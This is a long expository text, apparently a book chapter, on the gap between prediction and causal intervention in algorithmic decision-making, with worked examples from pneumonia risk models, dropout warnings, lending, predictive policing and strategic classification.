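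The lender can test the two hypotheses by offering a random half of its new borrowers automatic collection from their bank accounts. Defaults would fall among forgetful customers but not among those with empty accounts. Records of a million more old loans would not show which hypothesis is right if all of those borrowers paid by hand. If forgetfulness was the cause, a past late payment will predict very little once collection is automatic, and the formula's 40-point deduction for Ana will be a mistake.

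Patterns learned in one place can also fail in another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites outside evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Liu and colleagues note that buyers often cannot rely on a supplier's accuracy figures, because the supplier measured them on different people under different conditions.

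### Observing and intervening

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

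Suppose a hypothetical hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, where 5% die, compared with 10% of its other pneumonia patients. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthma patients would die. If the hospital used the observed death rates to choose "low-risk" patients to send home, it would include those with asthma, expecting 5 in every 100 to die when 20 would.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates the two figures. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases in which someone *observes* X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone *intervenes* to make X happen. For this hospital,

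P(death | asthma) = 5%

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 20%

Training on past cases estimates the first quantity, but the hospital needs the second to decide whom to send home. It cannot estimate the second from its records, because they contain no asthma patient who went home. Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*, which requires that every type of person in the data had some chance of each treatment. Another ten years of records from the same hospital would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

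Suppose a second hospital sends some asthma patients home, and its doctors choose mostly mild cases. Of its 1,000 asthma patients, half have mild cases and half have severe ones.

| Asthma patients | Sent home | Died | Intensive care | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 16 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Severe | 25 | 9 (36%) | 475 | 38 (8%) |
| All | 425 | 25 (5.9%) | 575 | 40 (7.0%) |

The bottom row makes intensive care look slightly harmful. Yet it halves the death rate among mild patients and cuts it by more than three quarters among severe ones. The overall comparison is misleading because the two groups contain different people. To estimate what would happen if the hospital sent everyone home, one takes the death rate at home for each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all asthma patients:

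P(death | do(home)) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 36% = 20%

The same calculation for intensive care gives a death rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%. The *causal effect* of intensive care, or the difference it makes, is therefore 15 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

This correction works only if the hospital recorded everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' chances. If doctors also reacted to how frightened a patient looked, and nobody recorded it, the calculation is off by an unknown amount. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about judges and caseworkers who respond to a person's demeanour. A randomised trial avoids the problem because patients are assigned to treatments at random, but no hospital could ethically randomly choose severe asthma patients to send home. The calculation also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients, which is false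 if intensive care runs out of beds.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. *Association* is about which things occur together, such as the share of asthma patients who die. *Intervention* is about what would happen if someone acted. *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently. Answers at one level do not in general settle questions at the next.

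Suppose a hospital sent 100 asthma patients home at random and 20 of them died. The family of one of the 20, Omar, asks whether intensive care would have saved him. About 5 of the 100 would have died in intensive care. If all 5 are among the 20 who died, intensive care would have saved the other 15. If they are 5 different people who happened to be safer at home, it would have saved all 20. The chance that it would have saved Omar is therefore between 75% and 100%. The trial alone cannot narrow this range, because nobody receives both treatments. People trying to establish whether a decision harmed a particular person face the same kind of question, and they cannot answer it with a good risk score.

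### How a readable model exposed the error

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, which combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can follow them. On one dataset, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients because they worried about faults in the network that they could not see. The strange asthma rule had come from a less accurate program that produced readable rules, and the researchers reasoned that the network had surely learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair that fault, but the network might also have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received faster treatment.

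Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each part separately. One graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model was much easier to read than random forests and still predicted slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

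An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error. Researchers test a model on patients left out of its training data, but these patients had received the same care as the patients in it. A model that treats asthma as protective therefore does better on the test. To notice the error, a person had to see the pattern and know enough medicine to doubt it.

People cannot work out the correct risk just by seeing a pattern. With the invented figures above, deleting the asthma term would give these patients a predicted risk of about 10%, the same as the others, when their risk at home is 20%. The 20% has to come from medical knowledge or other data. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but said it needed further investigation. According to a later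 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

According to the same abstract, such patterns are not necessarily right or wrong. A hospital that wants to know how many asthma patients will die under its current practice should use the 5%. It would be making a mistake if it used that figure to decide whether to withdraw the care that produced it.

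### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions do not require a causal estimate. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, since the umbrella will not affect the weather.

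They express the difference in a formula. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, such as rain. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella is worth carrying if it rains, so estimating this term requires a forecast. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, multiplied by how much the action changes it, so estimating it requires knowing a causal effect. This second term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, because the dance is useless unless it brings rain. Most decisions involve both terms.

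Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it does little for a patient who dies within the year. They used 3,305 facts from insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, fitted the model on 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died in that period. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did, according to their table of results. (Their text says 56%, but the lower figure fits better with their statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all such deaths.)

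They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients with a typical risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The forecast makes this exchange possible, but somebody still has to judge whether it is fair to the people who wait.

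Even this example relies on causal assumptions. The operation must have little effect on whether the patient survives the year, or the forecast would partly reflect the effect of the surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month for this reason. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found no sign of it in those patients' physiotherapy or visits for joint pain. The pneumonia project also looked like an umbrella problem until someone noticed that intensive care was affecting the outcome.

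A forecast can also suffice when people already know what the action does. Jail prevents a defendant from committing most new crimes before trial but takes away his freedom, so a judge deciding whether to jail him mainly needs a forecast of what he would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimate that better forecasts could reduce every category of crime and also lower the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. They add that such gains depend on a clear link between predictions and decisions, and on sound estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. Some American courts use the same risk scores to choose people for supervised release, which can range from electronic tags to counselling. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of supervised release on reoffending is unclear, so a judge considering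 it needs an estimate of that effect as well as a forecast of risk.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, make a broader case for prediction. They calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each field, the ratio of benefits to net public cost was infinite, which means that the algorithm produced benefits at no net cost to the government. They conclude that governments should spend much more on developing and testing such systems, but state that their results do not show that anyone should expand the particular algorithms they examined.

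A forecast may be enough for part of the benefits office's decision. A suspension cannot change whether Lena received too much housing allowance last month, so the office can predict that without knowing what the suspension would do. But the suspension may cause her to lose her home, and the overpayment score was never trained to predict that.

### Knowing that a treatment works and knowing how

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque predictive systems in medicine by pointing out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London also thinks medical theories are often less reliable than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast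 and surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong, but by then many women had undergone needlessly severe operations. London concludes that a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" because it could lead to deaths.

London's argument depends on the difference between knowing *that* an action works and knowing *how* it works. A randomised trial of aspirin compares people who take it with similar people who do not, so it estimates P(relief | do(aspirin)) directly, even if nobody knows the mechanism. The evidence behind the asthma score was much weaker, because nobody had tested what happened to asthma patients without intensive care. His examples justify using a treatment without knowing how it works when there is good evidence that it does,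 but not using an untested pattern to choose a treatment.

London accepts this limit. He says the pneumonia model accurately predicted deaths under usual care, but that such a system should not be expected to answer the separate causal question of how to improve patients' outcomes. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and he wants trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under current practice. He also thinks readable models carry a risk, because a doctor who can read a list of associations may mistake them for causes and act on them.

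*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". The pneumonia project gives this defence some support, because the usual accuracy test would have approved the dangerous model and a readable one revealed the danger. But a careful trial with a rule for stopping early would also have revealed it, at some risk to the first patients. Where such a trial is too dangerous or too slow, reading the model is one of the few checks left.

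Knowing how a treatment works is most useful when conditions differ from those of the trial. London takes an example from Aristotle, in which one person knows from experience that chicken keeps people healthy, while another knows that lean meat does and that chicken is lean. Both can prescribe chicken, but only the second knows what to suggest when there is no chicken. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trial. A theory gives them a reason to expect the same effect, although the history of mastectomy shows that such theories can be wrong.

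### How well data predict the course of a life

Anderson assumed that rich data about people would yield good predictions. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017, tested this assumption. The contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents, teachers and children, and visited homes. Contestants received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and a parent's job loss, for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

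The organisers measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula did almost as well using only four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they mostly failed on the same families.

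This is strong evidence that clever methods could not extract much more from these data. It is less certain whether more data would help, since a dataset of 4,242 families is far smaller than the petabytes Anderson described. Salganik and colleagues also warn that other outcomes and other groups may be more predictable.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 5% of families face eviction, and a model selects a tenth of all families. Of those selected, 20% will be evicted, compared with about 3% of the rest. The model's R² is only 0.05, but the selected families have four times the average risk. A city could reasonably use the list to offer help with rent, but not to take something away from these families, because 80% of them would not have been evicted.

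Salganik and colleagues note that researchers have published more than 750 articles using the same data, and that many believe they now understand these lives better. Those researchers may understand less than they think, or prediction may be a poor measure of understanding. A researcher might establish that eviction harms children's grades without being able to predict any one child's grades, because hundreds of other things also affect grades. In the pneumonia case, the reverse happened: the predictions were accurate, but the belief about what protects patients was false.

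### Whether accurate warnings helped students in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts which pupils will fail to finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race. Schools receive a list with a label beside each name, coloured green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first but does not require it.

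*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of results for more than 200,000 students. About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, against 70% of those with a high-risk label. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that life outcomes are hard to predict. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because R² can be low even when labels separate students this well. If a quarter of students had the high-risk label and the rest the low-risk label, the labels alone would give an R² of about 0.16. Contestants in the Fragile Families Challenge also had no geographic information, for privacy reasons, while much of the Wisconsin system's accuracy comes from knowing a child's school and district.

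Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design* to find out whether the labels helped students. Students who score just above or just below the threshold between two labels are nearly alike, apart from the label and whatever schools do because of it. A jump in graduation rates at the threshold would be evidence of a causal effect. The researchers estimated a 5% increase in the chance of graduating on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the labels may have helped noticeably or not at all. The method also provides little evidence about students far from the threshold, including those at the greatest risk.

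The 70% figure doesn't settle the matter either, because many high-risk labels may have been mistaken, or schools may have helped these students and some graduated as a result. Predictions that affect the outcomes they predict raise more problems of this kind.

The result may be weak because a teacher cannot tell from a red label what to do. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to act effectively on a warning. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, roughly half of the schools received a warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in the same trial. At Georgia State University,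 by contrast, advising that drew on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, according to Liu and colleagues. The students got an adviser along with the warning, so the trial cannot show how much the prediction contributed.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Its schools are so segregated by income and race that, within a school, a student's own characteristics add little to the prediction. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. A programme that chose whole schools and districts would, by their calculation, reach students at least as suitable for help as those chosen by individual scores, and would be cheaper and easier to justify. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. The calculation assumes that help works equally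 well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If some students benefit far more than others, information about individuals could still be valuable. Perdomo and colleagues advise against applying their conclusion to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City.

### Choosing people by risk or by effect

The features that matter most in a prediction are a poor guide to what a school should change. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), which applies causal models to student records, reviews this criticism of the field. Course failures are among the best predictors of dropping out. But a university that stopped failing students would lose that warning sign and might not retain any more of them, because failure may only be a symptom of illness, long working hours or poor teaching earlier on.

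Liu and colleagues propose including the intervention in a system's design from the start. They write Y(0) for the outcome a person would have without help and Y(1) for the outcome with help. A system that selects by risk ranks people by their expected outcome without help, E[Y(0) | X], and helps those whose expected outcome is worst. A system that selects by effect ranks people by the expected difference help would make, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], and helps those with the largest expected difference.

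Suppose a school has 100 places for tutoring and two groups of 100 students. In one group, 40% would graduate without tutoring and 45% with it. In the other, 60% would graduate without it and 80% with it. If the school selects students by their risk of dropping out, it tutors the first group and gains 5 graduates. If it selects them by how much tutoring would help, it tutors the second group and gains 20. Even a perfect forecast of who will drop out would not show which group benefits more from tutoring.

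The school could still have good reason to choose the first group. Many people think help should go first to those in the greatest need, even if it achieves less. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim and ask institutions to state it openly, so that others can debate the trade-off. The school could also look for a kind of help that works better for the first group.

Selecting students by the expected effect of help requires better evidence than selecting them by risk. Somebody must have given the help to some students and withheld it from similar ones, ideally at random, and the effect for each type of student is harder to estimate than the average effect. Even a good estimate may not change decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that used estimated effects to suggest the best employment programme for each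 jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

A more modest option is to predict the outcome separately under each available decision. A hospital would then have separate figures for a patient's risk at home and in intensive care, and the asthma patients would no longer look safe to send home. An ordinary score, P(Y | X), hides this difference because it combines everyone in the records, whatever was done for them. Such a score also goes out of date when practice changes. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that don't reflect recent reforms. If a court starts sending defendants reminders of their hearings and more of them attend, a score trained on older cases will keep overstating their risk of missing one.

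## When predictions change what they predict

A risk score can also change its own accuracy, because people act on it. When a bank expects an applicant to default, it may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts.

The bank's prediction is *self-fulfilling*. Other predictions are *self-defeating*, as when an app reports that a road is clear and so many drivers switch to it that traffic builds up. Wisconsin's dropout warnings would be self-defeating if they worked, because a school that helps a red-labeled student graduate makes the label wrong. Either way, the altered outcomes enter the records used to train the next model.

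Economists noticed the problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because a forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic, because at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. That forecast need not lead to a good outcome.

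### A forecast that causes half the defaults

Suppose a lender approves everyone in a group of similar borrowers and sets the interest according to their predicted default rate, p. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so the actual default rate is

0.10 + 0.5p

In the old records, everyone paid a basic rate with no charge for risk, and 10% defaulted. The first model therefore predicts 10%. Each year the lender retrains the model on the latest loans.

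| Year | Forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The forecast ends up exactly right, as 20 of every 100 borrowers default. But only 10 of those 20 would have defaulted at the basic rate. The other 10 default because the forecast raised their interest rate.

The lender cannot discover this by checking accuracy. It predicted that 20% would default, and 20% did. A million more loans on the same terms would confirm the figure. In the first year, 15% defaulted instead of the predicted 10%, but a recession could have caused the same gap, and retraining then removed it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

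To measure the extra defaults, the lender has to intervene as well as observe. It could offer the basic rate to a randomly chosen half of new borrowers. About 10% of them would default, compared with 20% of the others, and the difference is the effect of the higher rate.

Without an experiment, the lender needs at least a record of the forecast it made for each borrower, and some borrowers who were alike but received different forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that such pairs may not exist if the forecast is a fixed, continuous function of the features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a borrower's features from the effect of her forecast. Coarse labels make this easier. The Wisconsin study relied on students who had nearly the same score but got different colours.

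The experiment would not prove that the lender should drop the charge for risk. If the charge covers exactly the losses the lender predicts, 20% is the lowest forecast at which it doesn't lose money. But once the lender knows that the charge itself causes half the defaults, it has a reason to try alternatives such as smaller loans or a longer repayment period.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop the usual assumption that acting on a prediction leaves the data unchanged. They write θ for a model's settings, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the population of cases that results when an institution uses that model. Z is one case from this population, with its features and its outcome. The *performative risk* of a model is

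PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of loss(Z; θ)

This is the model's average error on the cases that arise once people act on its predictions. θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model has produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The lender's 20% forecast is stable. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

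Retraining is sure to settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes with the data or the settings. For the lender, with squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2. The condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1, and each round of retraining halves the distance to 20%.

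If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose every driver takes a road when an app gives less than a 50% chance of a jam, and avoids it otherwise. A low forecast causes a jam, so the retrained model predicts one. The road then stays empty, the next model predicts no jam, and the forecasts alternate forever. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several ways to make retraining steadier, including one that limits how much the model can change in each round, and notes that some methods may increase bias against groups with more varied data.

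A stable model may not be the best one. At the lender's stable forecast of 20%, the average squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicted 0% and charged the basic rate, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. The 0% forecast is wrong about the default rate, but its performative risk is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. Retraining would not lead the lender to this forecast, because it starts from 10% and moves away from 0%.

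How much this matters depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss meets certain conditions and people's reactions change the data only a little. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that the two can be far apart in general, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly. Those methods need some knowledge of how people would respond to models that nobody has used yet.

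### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals can have the same problem after deploying a model once, without retraining it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of living another six months. It builds a model from old records, in which patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner. The model therefore predicts shorter survival for these patients, and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

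Invented numbers show what happens to the model's measured performance. The hospital used to treat everyone, and it has 100 patients of each type.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

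Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. It distinguishes more sharply between patients who survive and those who die because the new policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. They also ran simulations, without patient data. Harm together with better separation occurred at ordinary sizes of treatment effect, and did not require one group to respond much more strongly than the other.

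A policy that helps patients can also make a model less accurate. If a hospital that treated nobody starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, fewer of them fall ill. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, so the model separates the two groups less well. A regulator who saw only the drop in accuracy might withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

Another common check compares the predicted rate with the actual one. A model that passes is *calibrated*. The radiotherapy model would fail, because it predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But a successful treatment policy would also make the predictions wrong. Within their setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it has made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody's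 treatment changed or because it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. If the hospital retrained the radiotherapy model, the model would predict 20% and pass the check, and the hospital would continue to deny treatment to the same patients.

They recommend trials that give randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They found that American and European drug regulators mostly called for monitoring predictive performance in their guidance, which could let a model like this one pass.

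### Policing and the records it produces

Police face a further difficulty because patrols affect both how much crime occurs and how much of it is recorded. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, relied on predictions from past drug arrests. They used a published algorithm in which each recorded event raises the predicted rate for the small area where it occurred, and the effect fades over time. If police had made more arrests in some neighbourhoods because of racial bias, the predictions would lead them to send more patrols there, and arrests made on those patrols could then be used to justify further patrols.

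*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. In a simplified version, a city has one patrol and two districts with equal crime. Each day the city sends the patrol to a district chosen at random, in proportion to the crimes recorded so far, and the patrol records one crime wherever it goes. If the records start with six crimes in one district and four in the other, the first will receive 60% of the patrols on average, and new records don't tend to move the shares towards half each. If patrols find crime slightly more often in one district, that district eventually receives almost all the patrols.

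Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that in effect gives less weight to crimes discovered where police patrol more. If the patrol visits one district on 80% of days and the other on 20%, a crime it discovers in the first should count a quarter as much as one it discovers in the second. They also found that including crimes reported by the public weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it.

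These were models of what could happen, but field evidence came from a trial in Los Angeles in 2011–2013, which randomly assigned officers each day a map made by either an algorithm or a police analyst. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the areas marked by the algorithm as inside those marked by the analyst, but more crime occurred there, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two police divisions and lower in the third.

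Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold such software. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts already sent officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would show no difference. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so the trial provides little evidence about a system trained on drug arrests.

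*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2021) studies the effects of police patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the software began to include burglaries of homes and businesses, so officers' maps no longer marked some areas that the old version would have marked. Jabri compares marked areas with these unmarked ones and estimates that patrols prevented about 3 serious crimes for every 1,000 marked areas. But the racial disparity in arrests grew. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people, and there were signs of more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

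The two effects feed back in opposite directions. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records and the algorithm sends fewer patrols. If patrols turn up more traffic offences and the algorithm learns from those, it sends more patrols. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the algorithm is set to predict. The evidence comes from one place, but it fits the earlier models, in which the runaway effect came from crimes that police discovered themselves.

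Lists of individuals can produce a more direct loop. In 2013 Chicago police piloted a list of people they thought most at risk of gun violence, intending to offer them preventive help. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One possible reason is that officers used the list to find suspects. If so, checking the list against arrests would overstate how well it predicted who commits shootings.

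Researchers still lack data on the full feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) calls for studies that record, round after round, what a system recommended, how people reacted and how the next model learned from those reactions. Researchers still use simulations instead. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes one based on Baltimore, in which patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over about a year.

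### Gaming and improvement

People also respond to being scored. Ana, whose score is 50 points too low for a loan, could borrow 5,000 euros from her sister for the week she applies. Her savings would rise from 3,000 to 8,000 euros and her score would reach 500, but she would be no more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which the institution first chooses a rule, and each person then changes her features if the better result is worth the effort or expense. It connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Lenders often cite this worry as a reason to keep their formulas secret.

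Secrecy and tougher rules also affect people who are not gaming. If many applicants borrow money for a week to inflate their savings, the lender may raise its threshold to 550, and someone with a real score of 520 is refused a loan. She might have saved more if she had known that savings counted. An institution therefore has reason to distinguish gaming from improvement.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference in causal terms. *Gaming* changes the prediction but not the outcome that the institution cares about. *Improvement* changes the outcome as well. For a rule f, they measure

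I(f) = (average outcome after people respond to f) − (average outcome before)

If I(f) is greater than zero, the rule encourages improvement.

Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which are software that volunteers write and share. Skilled programmers contribute more. This may be because contributing builds skill, in which case applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. Or it may be because skilled people are more likely to contribute, and then applicants who respond to the rule improve their CVs but not their programming. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

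Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a method could, for any set of features, either find a rule that encourages improvement or correctly determine that none exists. If applicants can change only their contributions and the goal is to raise their skill, the method would find a rule exactly when contributions build skill. Its result would therefore reveal the direction of cause and effect, and one could repeat the test for every pair of related features. So any method that solves the incentive problem must also solve a causal problem that past data alone generally cannot settle. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way always improves its effect, which holds in many standard models but not all.

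Good incentives are still possible. The company could run an experiment, such as paying a random group of junior programmers to contribute and testing their skill later. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes another option, which is to learn from how applicants respond. If applicants contribute much more after the rule becomes known and the people the company hires are no better, contributions were probably a symptom of skill.

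An institution may still have reason to use features that do not cause the outcome. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but students will learn if studying is the easiest way to raise their marks. They may not learn if buying the answers is easier. People's behavior depends on how hard each option is as well as on the rule.

Gaming can also be legitimate. Lena, whose irregular pay caused the benefits office to flag her claim, might ask her employer to pay her the same amount each month. That would lower her score without changing whether she is entitled to the money, so it counts as gaming under the causal definition. But she is entitled to it, so the change would correct the system's mistake. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the argument that gaming can let people exercise control over a rule, and that this control can be legitimate whatever the institution thinks of it.

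### Making people easier to predict

An institution that can influence people has two ways to reduce its errors. Let φ be the model it uses now and θ a new one, and write Risk(θ, D) for the error of θ on the data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary *learning*. The bracket is the change in error that comes from changing people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*. When the lender changes its forecast from 20% to 0%, the first term rises from 0.16 to 0.20, since the new forecast fits today's borrowers worse. But the change in their behaviour then lowers the error by 0.10.

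In that case steering helps the borrowers, but it can also harm them. Suppose 40% of a second group default at the basic interest rate, and the group reacts to higher interest in the same way.

| Group | Actual default rate | Stable forecast | Forecast with the least error | Defaults under that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.10 + 0.5p | 20% (error 0.16) | 0% (error 0.10) | 10% |
| Riskier | 0.40 + 0.5p | 80% (error 0.16) | 100% (error 0.10) | 90% |

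A lender that cared only about predicting accurately would predict that its riskier borrowers will default, then charge them so much that nearly all of them did. No sensible lender would do this, because defaults cost money. The incentive to make people more predictable is more realistic for a video platform that profits from correctly guessing what they will watch. The platform can learn a viewer's varied tastes, or make her easier to predict by showing her one kind of video until she watches little else.

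How far a firm can steer people depends on its market position. *Performative Power* (2022) measures this as, roughly, the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any action open to it. A firm with no such power has to work with people's data as it is. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, two firms that offer identical services have none, and personalizing predictions increases a firm's power. A benefits office resembles the monopoly because Lena cannot claim her housing allowance anywhere else.

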